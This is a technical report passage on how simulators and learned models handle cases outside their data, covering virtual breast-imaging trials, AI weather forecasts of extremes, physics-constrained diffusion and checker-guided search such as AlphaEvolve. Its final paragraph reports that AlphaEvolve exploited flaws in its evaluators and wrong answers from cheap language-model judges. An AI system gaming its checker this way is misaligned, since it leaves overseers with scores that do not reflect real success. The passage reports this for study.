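The attenuation law is well established, but a full simulator also includes models of anatomy, disease and imaging equipment. Only a comparison with real patients can test them together. *Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography* (Badano, Graff and colleagues, 2018) reports such a test, called VICTRE. It used computer simulation to repeat a clinical trial that a manufacturer had run to get a new kind of breast scan approved.

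Ordinary digital mammography produces one flat picture, in which healthy tissue can hide a tumor. Tomosynthesis takes pictures from many angles and reconstructs the breast in slices. The human trial took about four years. About 400 women at seven sites had both scans, and 31 radiologists read the images.

The virtual trial had 2,986 patients with digital breasts made by a procedure that generates tissue at random, in a mix of sizes and densities meant to mirror the human trial. Software flattened each breast to between 3.5 and 6 cm, as a mammography machine would, and inserted lesions in about two thirds of the patients. Each lesion was either a 5 mm mass with spiky edges or a cluster of five tiny calcium deposits. The device model copied a commercial scanner, including the size of its X-ray source and the thickness of its detector. Thirty computational readers, statistical programs trained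 on sample images, then scored each image for signs of a lesion.

Both trials measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen image with a lesion gets a higher score than one without. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Lesions | Virtual: mammography | Virtual: tomosynthesis | Virtual: gain | Human: mammography | Human: tomosynthesis | Human: gain |
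|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.901 | 0.960 | +0.059 | 0.818 | 0.861 | +0.043 |
| Masses | 0.830 | 0.921 | +0.090 | 0.858 | 0.923 | +0.065 |
| Calcium deposits | 0.971 | 0.998 | +0.027 | 0.796 | 0.749 | −0.047 |

The overall gains agree within the human trial's standard error of 0.017, and a regulator would have reached the same decision from either trial. For calcium deposits, however, there was a gain in the virtual trial but a loss in the human trial, and the two results are more than two standard errors apart. Badano and colleagues suggest this is because virtual patients hold perfectly still, so the tiny deposits look sharper than they would in a clinic. The human trial also counted any lesion with some calcium in it as a calcium deposit.

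The accuracy of each type of scan also differed between the two trials. Mammography, for example, scored 0.90 in the virtual trial and 0.82 in the human one. The computational readers had an easier task because they were told exactly where to look. *In silico imaging clinical trials* adds that they also knew the lesion's shape in advance, and that this shape never varied.

Badano and colleagues had also adjusted the lesions during early trial runs until mammography performed about as well as published studies report, so its accuracy was partly a result of this tuning. They did not analyze tomosynthesis results during the tuning, so the gain from tomosynthesis was a prediction.

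About 15% of the lesions in the human trial were distorted or asymmetric tissue rather than masses or calcium deposits, but the virtual trial included no lesions of these kinds. A simulator produces only what somebody has programmed, so it can lack a whole kind of case, just as an archive can.

### Setting the size and the dose

The VICTRE team aimed to match a particular group of patients, whereas Sizikova and colleagues used the same software to vary the patients and the machine on purpose. Their data set, M-SYNTH, contains images of 1,200 digital breasts, 300 in each of four density classes. They used three radii for the masses (5, 7 and 9 mm), three mass densities (equal to that of normal glandular tissue, 6% higher and 10% higher) and five radiation doses from 20% to 100% of the recommended level.

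That makes 150 usable combinations of breast type, mass size, mass density and dose, with about 300 images of each. An archive of 45,000 real mammograms would have thousands of examples of some combinations and none of others, and no doctor would X-ray a patient five times to compare doses. The only gaps in M-SYNTH are 9 mm masses in the two denser breast types, which are too small in the simulation to hold a mass of that size. The hospital's archive, by contrast, lacked large left-lobe tumors only because of which patients it happened to include.

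To see whether the simulated images behave like real ones, Sizikova and colleagues trained a network to detect masses in 410 real mammograms and tested it on M-SYNTH. It scored lower than networks trained on the simulated images but showed similar trends, detecting larger and denser masses more easily and doing worse on dense breasts. I think this is a modest test, because almost any reasonable simulator would make a bigger mass easier to see.

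If a user asked for a 20 mm mass, the X-ray part of the simulator would handle it as reliably as a 5 mm one, since the same physics applies to both. But the mass itself comes from a separate mathematical model of how spiky tumors look. If large tumors tend to have dead tissue at the center and that model leaves it out, the simulator will produce a physically accurate X-ray image of an unrealistic tumor.

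### Where the digital bodies come from

How far a simulator can go beyond existing patients depends mostly on the body models it uses. *Synthetic Data in Radiological Imaging* (Sizikova, Badal and colleagues, 2024) divides these models into two groups.

Patient-derived models start from scans of real people, in which someone outlines the organs and assigns each one the physical properties of its tissue. A widely used example, XCAT, adapts a few reference bodies to many patients' scans and can simulate breathing and a beating heart. Knowledge-based models, such as the breasts in VICTRE and M-SYNTH, generate anatomy from rules whose numbers come from physical and biological measurements.

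A patient-derived model is limited by the patients and the scanner used to build it. According to the review, a model built without anyone who had advanced breast cancer may not capture the disease at all. A body rebuilt from scans also lacks any detail too fine for the scanner to record. If the hospital turned its 1,000 scans into 1,000 digital livers, it could simulate them at a lower dose or on a different scanner, and those images would be new in a useful sense. But none of the livers would have a ruptured tumor or a 30 mm tumor, however accurately the program tracked the photons.

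The hospital could insert a simulated tumor into a scan of a real patient's liver. The review cites a study in which radiologists could not tell children's liver scans with inserted lesions from real ones. A knowledge-based model could simulate a rupture if someone specified where the blood goes and how strongly it absorbs X-rays. That information would come from textbooks and surgeons, and the result would represent patients only as well as the information does.

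### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Weather forecasting allows sharper comparisons than medicine, because thousands of local records are broken every year and researchers can run learned and physical models on the same days. The learned models in the following tests predict a later state of the atmosphere from the current one, whereas a generative model that samples draws new examples from a population. The results therefore bear on whether a network can be accurate outside its training data, but only indirectly on image generators.

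Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, ran the cleanest experiment. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but too rare to be in the record. They worked with FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the weather in steps of six hours, and trained it from scratch on different versions of the years 1979 to 2015:

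- the complete data
- the data without any moment when a tropical storm of roughly Category 3 to 5 was active anywhere, which removed 25% of the samples
- the data with a random 25% removed but all of those storms kept
- the data without such storms in the western Pacific only
- the data without such storms in the North Atlantic only

They trained five networks on each version, 25 in all, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. Each storm's forecasts started from 51 slightly different initial conditions.

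Sun and colleagues measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its center, which is lower in stronger storms. They had removed samples with tropical pressures below 988 hectopascals (hPa) from some networks' training data, and the test storms all went below 970. The networks trained on the complete data, or with random removals, followed the storms fairly well, though they underestimated the strongest. The networks trained without strong storms followed the test storms for about a day, and then their forecasts leveled off at around 980 hPa. None of these forecasts reached the storms' actual lowest pressures. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in training, these networks predicted that it would weaken, much as the video models in an earlier experiment shifted balls' speeds toward those in their training data.

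Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem, because the networks trained without strong storms predicted everyday global weather, weak storms and the paths of strong storms as well as the other networks did.

The training data for these networks also contained pressures of 960 hPa, because they still included deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics. Those systems draw their energy from a different source, and their pressure and wind are less closely linked. So in one sense, a tropical storm with very low pressure was an unseen combination, since the training data contained tropical storms and very low pressures only separately.

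Removing strong storms in a single ocean from the training data did much less harm. Networks trained without strong western Pacific storms still predicted that the test storms there would intensify, often to below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 storms, they did about as well as networks trained on the full dataset. The North Atlantic result was similar. The networks could generalize from strong tropical storms in one ocean to those in another, but not from weak storms to strong ones.

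The experiment also tested whether the forecasts obey physics. A little above the surface, the inward push of the pressure difference in a storm nearly balances the outward forces on the circling wind:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{V^2}{r} + fV.$$

Here $V$ is the wind speed at distance $r$ from the center, $g$ is gravity, $Z$ is the height of a surface of constant pressure and $f$ measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. A physical model satisfies this balance because it follows from the model's equations. FourCastNet violated the balance within about 200 km of the center, even when trained on all the storms. Its successful forecasts were therefore not physically consistent, so the missing balance doesn't explain why the other networks failed.

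Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet, an older model, partly because it takes little compute to train. They expect newer models to share the weakness because they learn in the same way, but nobody has repeated the experiment on them.

### Records, and how to score them

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared how well three learned models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi) and HRES, the high-resolution physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, forecast record-breaking weather. For every land location and calendar month, they found the most extreme temperatures and winds between 1979 and 2017, then collected the cases in 2020 that broke those records. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

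The learned models mostly beat HRES when all days were counted, but HRES had smaller errors on record-breaking events at almost every lead time (how far ahead the forecast is made). The learned models predicted too few records and made them too mild, and the shortfall grew almost linearly with the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. HRES has no such cap because its equations stay the same when conditions pass a historical record.

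The growing shortfall is weaker evidence of a cap than it looks. These learned models are trained to predict a single number close to the average of all the outcomes that could follow from today's weather, and even a perfect forecast of that average would show a growing shortfall without any cap. Suppose tomorrow's temperature follows a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C, and the local record is 40 °C. The best possible average forecast is 38 °C. On the 2% of such days that break the record, the temperature averages 40.4 °C, so the forecast is 2.4 degrees too low. On days above 41 °C, it is 3.3 degrees too low on average.

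This argument, which two research teams made in October 2026, does not explain why HRES did better, so HRES must have had some other advantage. A single run of a perfect physical model would also average 38 °C on those days, because it starts from the same information and is as likely to land below the mean as above it.

Part of HRES's advantage may come from the choice of reference data. Zhang and colleagues compared the main learned models with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model, but compared HRES with its own initial analysis of each day's weather. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 2020 comparison for forecasts two days ahead. On heat and cold records, the learned models had smaller errors than HRES when ERA5 was the reference for all of them, but HRES had smaller errors when its own analysis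 was the reference. On wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either reference.

Zhang and colleagues tested only models that give a single forecast. Probabilistic models produce an ensemble, a set of possible outcomes that users can use to estimate the chance of a record. Dumé (2026) reports in *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* that Zhang's team suspected these models would have similar limits. Results for heat so far suggest that they don't.

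Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared two learned models with the European Centre's physical ensemble on record heat over land in 2022. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of a record and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not). Three days ahead, the Brier score was 24% lower than the physical ensemble's for Google's WeatherNext 2 and 21% lower for WeatherGen. Between 39% and 45% of the heat records were hotter than every member of the physical ensemble, while 9% to 17% were hotter than every member of WeatherNext 2's ensemble. The learned models were also better when the forecasts were compared with measurements from 5,778 weather stations, though by less. The results were mixed when the forecasts were compared with ERA5.

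Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four probabilistic models on heat, cold and wind in the same year. They scored only the part of each forecast beyond the old record, and included days without a record so that false alarms would count. For forecasts two days ahead, all four models beat the physical ensemble by 18% to 34% on heat and 34% to 41% on cold. On wind, three were 16% to 19% better, and the fourth, a deliberately small model, was 29% worse. The advantages shrank for forecasts further ahead.

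There is little evidence on records broken by a wide margin, because only 28 heat cases exceeded the old record by more than twice the typical year-to-year variation in the monthly maximum. The learned models led at this threshold by 55% to 62%, but mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. On the 28 cases alone, WeatherNext 2 scored 18% worse than the physical ensemble. Scoring only those cases favors a system that predicts extremes too often, as the physical ensemble did.

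These results are consistent with the experiment with the missing storms, because a local record can still fall within a global model's training distribution. The heat that broke London's record in July 2022 is common in southern Spain, and the learned models were trained on decades of Spanish summers. This resembles the transfer between oceans that Sun and colleagues describe. Van Velthoven and colleagues also point out that a new local record may resemble conditions from elsewhere, and Wessel and colleagues say that their results do not rule out a failure to extrapolate. No one has yet retrained a probabilistic model without the hottest days anywhere on Earth.

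Learned models have also forecast real hurricanes very well. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) announces forecasts that can give an extra day of warning. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that by September DeepMind's model had predicted storm tracks in 2026 more accurately than any other public model and than the US National Hurricane Center's own forecasts. When Hurricane Isaias formed in October, conventional models at first predicted that it would head toward southeastern Louisiana. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that DeepMind's model predicted a track toward the western Florida Panhandle from the start, and the storm made landfall there as a Category 2 hurricane.

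This success is weak evidence of skill on storms beyond the training data. Large-scale winds steer a hurricane, and those winds are not rare, which is why even the networks trained without strong storms predicted tracks well. Isaias was also far from the strongest storm on record. A better test would be to forecast the strength of a storm more intense than any in the archive.

### What simulators get wrong

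Equations hold only under certain conditions. The exponential law is exact for X-rays of a single energy, but an X-ray tube emits many energies, and tissue stops the weaker photons first. Suppose half the photons have $\mu = 0.3$ and half have $\mu = 0.7$, which keeps the average at 0.5. The transmissions at 2 and 6 cm are 0.398 and 0.090. A straight line through their logarithms, which would be exact for a single energy, predicts 0.0097 at 12 cm. This is 29% below the correct value of 0.0138, because mostly penetrating photons are left at that depth. A simulator avoids this error if it tracks each photon's energy, but not if it uses a single average value of $\mu$.

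Designers also leave processes out to save time. Ray tracing, a faster alternative to Monte Carlo, treats X-rays as straight lines from the source to each pixel. Sizikova and colleagues note in a 2024 review that this may not be enough when scattered photons or the exact pattern of noise matter. Small-scale processes near the ground at night are hard to represent in weather models. Wessel and colleagues found that the physical ensemble predicted extreme heat less often than it occurred, and that its probabilities were much more reliable at lead times that fall mostly during the day than at those mostly at night.

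Detailed simulations take a lot of computing time. A virtual VICTRE patient took about 8 hours on an ordinary processor and half an hour on a graphics processor, and M-SYNTH took about two weeks on a computing cluster. Replacing the slowest steps with neural networks can reduce this time.

Simulated images may also differ from real ones in ways that are hard to notice. The usual check is to show experts pairs of images, one real and one synthetic, and ask which is real. *Observer-study-based approaches to quantitatively evaluate the realism of synthetic medical images* (Liu, Wolfe and colleagues, 2023) tested this with physically simulated PET scans, which show where a radioactive tracer collects in the body. Six readers with 7 to 40 years of experience had limited ability to tell the scans apart. Liu and colleagues stress that even a score of 50%, the score expected from guessing, would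 not prove that the distributions of real and simulated images match.

An expert may be unable to tell generated pictures from real ones even when their distributions differ. In the cat example from the start of this report, if 10% of the real pictures and 90% of the generated ones show caracals, the rest show tabbies, and every picture is flawless, an expert who judges each picture only for realism will score 50%. An ideal observer who knew both distributions and saw one real and one generated picture would pick the tabby as real whenever the two differed, and would be right 90% of the time overall. Liu and colleagues prove that a score of 50% implies matching distributions only if the observer is ideal, but computing the ideal observer's score requires knowing both distributions.

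This matters for simulators because their physics usually doesn't set the frequencies. If the user draws properties $x$ and settings $y$ from a distribution $q(x,y)$, the images follow

$$p_{\text{sim}}(r) = \int p(r \mid x, y)\; q(x,y)\; dx\, dy.$$

The equations determine $p(r \mid x,y)$, the images that a given body and machine can produce. The user chooses $q$, which sets how often each kind of patient appears. About 65% of the virtual patients in VICTRE had a lesion because Badano and colleagues wanted enough cases for precise statistics. In real screening, fewer than 1 woman in 100 has cancer. The simulator would work equally well at either rate, so it can show what a rare tumor would look like on a scan but not how many patients have one.

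Some simulators do compute frequencies, because they include the process that produces the cases. A climate model run for many simulated centuries generates its own storms, and researchers can count the strong ones. The rates can still be wrong. In Van Velthoven and colleagues' test, the physical ensemble predicted the most extreme heat records about eight times as often as they occurred in ERA5, perhaps partly because its climate differs slightly from ERA5's. A breast simulator has no equations for why tumors arise, so its tumor rates have to come from patient data and are affected by the gaps in those data.

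## Adding rules, simulations and checks to a learned generator

Researchers can give a learned generator some of the knowledge that a simulator contains. They can add it through the network's design, training objective, training examples or sampling steps, or through a test of its output.

### Known equations

Suppose every valid sample lies on the circle $x^2 + y^2 = 1$. The residual, $R = x^2 + y^2 - 1$, is the amount by which a sample misses this equation.

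The strictest method builds the equation into the architecture. The network outputs an angle $\theta$, and a fixed last step computes $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, so every output is on the circle, however badly the training went. This requires a formula that produces only valid outputs, which is easy to write for a circle but rarely available for something like turbulent air. The formula also doesn't control how often each point is generated, so the generator could still cover only half the circle.

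A looser method adds the squared residual to the denoising loss, with a weight $\eta$:

$$\|\hat x - x_0\|^2 + \eta\,\|R(\hat x)\|^2.$$

Here $x_0$ is the training sample and $\hat x$ is the network's estimate of it. *Characterizing and Mitigating Distributional Bias in Physics-Informed Generative Models* (Bien, Darouich and colleagues, 2026) shows how this penalty can pull a generator away from its data. Suppose the network's typical error is 0.1, and the residual grows ten times as fast as the error near $x_0$ but only as fast as the error near another valid solution $y$. The penalty is then about $(10\times0.1)^2 = 1$ near $x_0$ and $0.1^2 = 0.01$ near $y$. If $y$ is 0.5 away from $x_0$ and $\eta = 1$, aiming at $y$ instead of $x_0$ adds 0.25 to the denoising loss but lowers the penalty by 0.99. Training therefore favors the wrong solution, $y$, which may not occur in the data.

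The simplest test used the circle in a ten-dimensional space and an equation that holds on the entire surrounding sphere. The sensitivity of the residual varied by a factor of 101 around the circle. As the penalty grew, the residual fell, but the samples moved away from the sensitive parts of the circle and drifted out of its plane. When the sensitivity was constant, the samples stayed evenly spread around the circle.

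The results on physical equations were mixed. On Burgers' equation, which describes a simple flow that develops steep fronts, the penalty cut the average residual from 0.25 to 0.11, but the mismatch with real solutions rose from 0.12 to 0.57, measured by a statistic that is 0 for identical distributions. Larger penalties produced nearly flat fields, because a fluid at rest satisfies the equation exactly. For flow through porous rock, the penalty cut the residual from 6.0 to 0.28 and slightly improved the match. Bien and colleagues propose measuring the sensitivity at the training sample, so that moving the estimate elsewhere cannot lower it. On Burgers' equation, this reduced the mismatch to 0.037, but the residual fell only to 0.23.

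### Correcting each sampling step

The equation can also be added after training. In *Diffusion models with physics-guided inference for solving partial differential equations*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary diffusion models on 4,000 solutions to each of three equations. The training solutions covered a limited range of each equation's coefficient, such as how quickly heat spreads.

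After each denoising step, a program smooths the field, computes the residual using the requested coefficient, changes the field to reduce the residual, and resets the edges to their known values. It smooths first because derivatives amplify noise. On a grid of 64 points per side, random noise of 0.01 in the field produces an error of about 100 in a second derivative. Smoothing allowed correction steps almost ten times as large, but it can blur sharp fronts.

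Yi and colleagues tested coefficients inside and outside the training range. The table gives the average error over 50 runs, relative to the size of the correct solution.

| Equation | Training range | Coefficients inside | Error | Coefficients outside | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson (steady state) | 1.0 to 2.0 | 1.35 and 1.65 | 2.8% and 3.7% | 0.90 and 2.05 | 2.4% and 4.7% |
| Heat | 0.02 to 0.05 | 0.031 and 0.043 | 4.4% and 3.9% | 0.015 and 0.055 | 4.9% and 4.0% |
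| Burgers | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.017 and 0.024 | 3.1% and 3.0% | 0.0075 and 0.0325 | 4.6% and 5.0% |

Errors barely rose outside the training range for the first two equations and rose by about half for Burgers' equation. But the test values lay beyond the range by only 5% to 17% of its width, and the circle-drawing networks of Sethi and colleagues also succeeded at that distance.

It is also unclear how much the network contributed. The equation, the requested coefficient and the edge values determine the solution, so the correction steps could in principle find it without training. Yi and colleagues note that their method becomes a classical solver when the noise goes to zero. They compared it with the same diffusion model without corrections, which had errors of 50% and 35% on the Poisson equation even inside the range. But that model never received the coefficient, so it could not identify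 the right solution. A more informative comparison would keep the corrections and remove the network. Yi and colleagues also tuned the size of the correction steps for each case, which is harder when nobody knows the answer.

A stricter version forces each step to satisfy the rule exactly. *Constrained Synthesis with Projected Diffusion Models* (2024) applies this to images of materials with a requested porosity, which is the share of pixels dark enough to count as damage. If an image is 40% dark and the request is 50%, the smallest correction darkens another 10% of the pixels, choosing the light ones closest to the threshold. The network then continues from the corrected image, and later steps can make the new dark pixels fit in. Correcting only once, at the end, also met the target but noticeably lowered image quality.

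Text prompts were much less reliable than constrained sampling. In *Training-Free Constrained Generation With Stable Diffusion Models* (2025), only 31.6% of the images from a text-conditioned model came within 10% of the requested porosity, while the constrained sampler met it exactly. Some of the requested values did appear in the training data, though rarely. *Neuro-Symbolic Generative Diffusion Models for Physically Grounded, Robust, and Safe Generation* (2025) reports that 7% of its training data was within five percent of the 50% porosity level.

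In theory, a strict rule makes the generator's range smaller. *Predict-Project-Renoise* (2026) defines the target as the learned distribution $p(x)$ restricted to the samples that obey the rule. If no sample in the support obeys it, the target does not exist. A sampler that forces the rule will still return a sample, but the rule controls only the property it constrains. If the hospital had a program that measured tumors, it could use the program to force a diameter of 30 mm, and the network would fill in the inside of the tumor based on the smaller ones in its training data.

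### Simulated and deliberately unrealistic training data

Another option is to simulate the missing cases and train on them. Zhongwei Zhang's team, which compared weather models on record-breaking days, suggests adding simulated extreme events to the training data, along with using hybrid models and training methods from extreme value statistics (*Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events*, Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release, 2026). The earlier experiment with missing storms gives some reason for optimism, since strong storms from one ocean helped networks predict strong storms in another. But a network trained on simulated storms would also learn the simulator's errors.

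Adding simulated cases also changes how often each kind of case appears in the output. If the hospital adds 100 simulated scans of 30 mm tumors to its 1,000 real scans, a generator that matches the combined data will show such a tumor in about 9% of its output. If the true share is 1%, that is nine times the correct rate. The hospital could correct this by making the generator take the diameter as an input and then drawing diameters at their true rates, but it would have to get those rates from another source.

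In *Exploring synthetic datasets for computer-aided detection*, Farhangi, Maynord and colleagues (2024) measured how much artificial cases help a network detect lung nodules, small lumps that may be cancer. They used a physical model of a chest with 48 manufactured nodules, 5 to 20 mm across, and scanned it 569 times on a real CT scanner, varying the settings and nodule positions. An earlier program had marked about 750 suspicious spots in each patient's scan, nearly all of them false alarms, and the network had to pick out the real nodules.

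They trained it on the labeled scans of the model chest and 400 unlabeled scans of patients, then tested it on 400 other patients with 520 nodules. It found 90% of the nodules with eight false alarms per scan, rejecting about 99% of the false candidates. In a separate test, adding the artificial scans to 50 labeled scans of patients raised a combined accuracy score by 6%. The artificial nodules cover only the sizes and shapes that somebody chose to manufacture. The study shows that artificial cases can help when real labels are scarce, but they didn't test whether a network can recognize a kind of nodule missing from both the artificial and the patient scans.

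Training images don't have to look real. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) has no fixed brightness scale, so the same tissue may be dark on one scanner and bright on another, and networks trained on one hospital's scans often fail at the next. Gopinath, Hoopes and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic data in generalizable, learning-based neuroimaging*, describe a family of tools that deal with this by training on brain images far more varied than any real ones. The program makes each image as follows:

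1. It picks a map of a brain in which every point has a label for its region, and stretches and warps the map at random.
2. It gives each region a random average brightness and a random amount of variation, so fluid may come out white in one image and dark gray in the next.
3. It adds blur, noise, uneven brightness and other defects, and often lowers the resolution.

The network receives only the image and learns to recover the warped map. The correct answer is always available because the program made the image from the map. SynthSeg, the first of these tools, divides a brain scan into 32 regions at 1 mm resolution. It works on scans from different machines and settings, although it was trained without real scans. Later tools use the same kind of images for other tasks. SynthStrip separates the brain from the skull, SynthMorph and EasyReg align two scans, and SynthSR converts a scan to higher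 resolution and a standard contrast.

SynthSeg's training images vary so widely in brightness that an unfamiliar scanner's output is likely to fall within their range, so the network doesn't really extrapolate in brightness. The anatomy varies less, because every image starts from a map of a real brain and warping a healthy brain doesn't add a tumor. Gopinath and colleagues warn that a network trained on maps of healthy adults may struggle with infants or serious disease. The method is also better suited to networks that interpret images than to networks that produce them, because a generator trained on images with white fluid and random gray tissue would produce similar images.

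### Learned stand-ins for slow simulators

Neural networks can also speed up simulators. In an X-ray image, scattered photons reach the wrong part of the detector and add a haze, which Monte Carlo simulation is slow to calculate. The review by Sizikova and colleagues lists deep scatter estimation, in which a network estimates the haze fast enough to keep up with a CT scanner. Joscha Maier and colleagues, who developed the method, reported results within about 2% of Monte Carlo. The haze is easier to learn than the image because it varies smoothly across the detector.

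Such a network is trained on pairs of simulator inputs and outputs and becomes a fast approximation of the simulator. It does not contain the simulator's equations, so its accuracy outside those pairs depends on how it happens to extrapolate. For example, the true transmission of the previous section's X-ray beam through $t$ centimeters is $e^{-0.5t}$. Suppose someone runs the simulator at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 cm and then replaces it with the fourth-degree polynomial that passes through all five results.

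| Thickness | Simulator | Stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 cm | 0.2865 | 0.2866 |
| 5.5 cm | 0.0639 | 0.0638 |
| 8 cm | 0.018 | 0.038 |
| 12 cm | 0.0025 | 0.65 |

Between 2 and 6 cm, the stand-in's predictions are within about 0.2% of the simulator's. At 8 cm its prediction is twice the correct value, and at 12 cm it predicts that 65% of the beam gets through instead of 0.25%. Tests between 2 and 6 cm would not have revealed these errors. The data-processing inequality applies again here, so the stand-in can't have more information than its five training runs and the assumption that the answer is a polynomial provide.

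The network of Bahl, Plehn and Revelli, which predicted rates of particle collisions beyond its examples, is an exception because theory guaranteed the shape of the function it had to learn. With most learned stand-ins for simulators, someone has to notice that a request is outside the stand-in's range, run the real simulator at that point and add the result to the training data. A hospital can't do this with an archive, because training can't supply data on patients missing from it.

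### Search with an exact checker

All the methods so far supply information before the generator finishes a sample. A checker adds information afterward, by testing the finished sample. Discarding the samples that fail only narrows the generator's distribution, as the strict rules above do, but basing the next proposals on the samples that pass can shift the distribution far from where it started.

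Suppose a program proposes numbers by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 to a starting value of 0, and the goal is to reach 10. A single proposal does so with a probability of about $10^{-23}$. Now suppose the program makes 100 proposals, and a checker picks the largest as the new starting value. The largest of 100 is on average 2.5 above the start, so after four rounds, or 400 proposals, the program is at about 10. The noise distribution stays the same, so the extra information comes from the checker, which supplies at most $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits per round by picking one proposal out of 100. The checker's results are new data, so this doesn't conflict with the data-processing inequality.

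The search depends on the checker giving partial credit. If the checker reported only whether a number had reached 10, all the early proposals would fail equally, and none would be a better starting point than the others.

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, runs this kind of loop on computer programs. A person writes an evaluator, a program that runs each candidate and scores the result. A language model receives some of the best candidates so far and generates changed versions. The evaluator scores these, and the best join the pool for the next round. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tested the system on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). It matched the best known result on most of them, improved on several, and fell short on some.

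They mostly had it evolve programs that search for a solution, rather than programs that write one down. Calling a language model is slow, but one call can produce a search program that then tries millions of candidates by itself. In another mode, a program had to work for many problem sizes at once, which favored general patterns. One such problem concerns a three-dimensional grid with $p$ points along each side, where $p$ is a prime number and lines that leave one side come back on the other. A Kakeya set is a set of grid points that contains a complete line in every direction, and the aim is to make it small. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a set of

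$$\tfrac14 p^3 + \tfrac78 p^2 - \tfrac18$$

points, a slight improvement on the best earlier bound. For $p = 13$ that is 697 of the 2,197 points. Two other AI systems then completed the work: Deep Think proved the formula and AlphaProof turned the proof into one that a computer could check line by line.

Users also supply information. On a related problem, AlphaEvolve found only weak constructions until Georgiev and colleagues told it that a certain better size was possible. Its constructions then improved immediately and eventually reached that size.

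Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues used an open-source version of the method in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026). Their problem is to fill a grid with zeros and as many ones as possible, so that no three rows and three columns have ones at all nine of their intersections. For a grid of 11 rows and 21 columns, a computer can check all 219,450 choices of three rows and three columns. Each candidate program produced two grids. The first earned points for its ones, with a bonus for matching or beating the record and a penalty for breaking the rule. The second could break the rule and still earn a little credit if it did so less often than expected.

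The search settled three open cases, including the 11 by 21 grid with 116 ones, by finding grids that matched upper limits other mathematicians had already proved. It set lower bounds in 41 more cases, at an estimated cost of $15 to $30 each. But it reached the best value in only four of seven cases with known answers, so some of the new bounds may also have room for improvement.

Some methods also retrain the model during the search. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) trains a language model on a single problem, with the checker's score as the reward, to find one exceptional solution. The method needs scores that vary continuously, for the reason given above. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) updates only a small model that suggests high-level changes, while a larger model writes the full solutions.

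### A counterexample that takes minutes to check

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. It says that if such a map can be undone near every point, it can be undone as a whole. The map can be undone near every point exactly when its Jacobian determinant, which is calculated from its derivatives, is a constant other than zero.

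On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. The mathematician Terence Tao explains it in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The map sends $(x, y, z)$ to

$$\begin{aligned}
&(1+xy)^3z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy),\\
&y + 3x(1+xy)^2z + 3xy^2(4+3xy),\\
&2x - 3x^2y - x^3z.
\end{aligned}$$

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map has no inverse because it sends $(0,0,-\tfrac14)$, $(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$ and $(-1,\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$ all to $(-\tfrac14,0,0)$. Anyone can check this with arithmetic. For example, the last coordinate of the second point's image is $2 + 4.5 - 6.5 = 0$.

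Finding the map is much harder. The Jacobian determinant of three polynomials of degree seven can have degree 18, so 1,329 nonconstant coefficients have to vanish, and the polynomials have only 360 coefficients to adjust. (Tao's post gives 1,299 and 120, but the argument is the same.) A random search would almost certainly fail. The map combines familiar ingredients in a new way. A typical cubic polynomial is a product of three linear ones, $L_1L_2L_3$, so it splits into a linear factor and a quadratic factor in three ways. Multiplying the two factors therefore sends three different inputs to the same output, and the counterexample is a carefully chosen slice of this multiplication map.

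Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the result with a proof checker and extended it to every dimension above three. The two-dimensional case is still open. Van den Essen, who had worked on the problem since 1985, wrote in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) that it was not clear how Alpöge had found the example beyond his use of AI. The counterexample is therefore a checkable discovery, but it did not necessarily come from a loop like AlphaEvolve's.

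These results are consistent with the limits on imitation. The work on hallucination showed that training text doesn't reveal which unseen statements are true, but a checker can test them one at a time. The rules of algebra already implied the counterexample, but a model that only imitates mathematical writing couldn't tell a correct map from the many that only look right. A checker doesn't help a model get frequencies right, though. This didn't matter to the mathematicians, who needed only one counterexample, but a hospital needs generated scans that show tumors in the right proportions. There is also no exact test for whether a scan could come from a real patient.

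### When the checker can be fooled

A search for high-scoring outputs also finds ones that score well only because the checker is flawed. Suppose a checker tests whether a function is positive by evaluating it at whole numbers. The function $\cos 2\pi x$ passes because it equals 1 at every whole number, but it equals −1 halfway between them. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit gaps of this kind, as well as wrong answers from cheap language models used in the evaluation.

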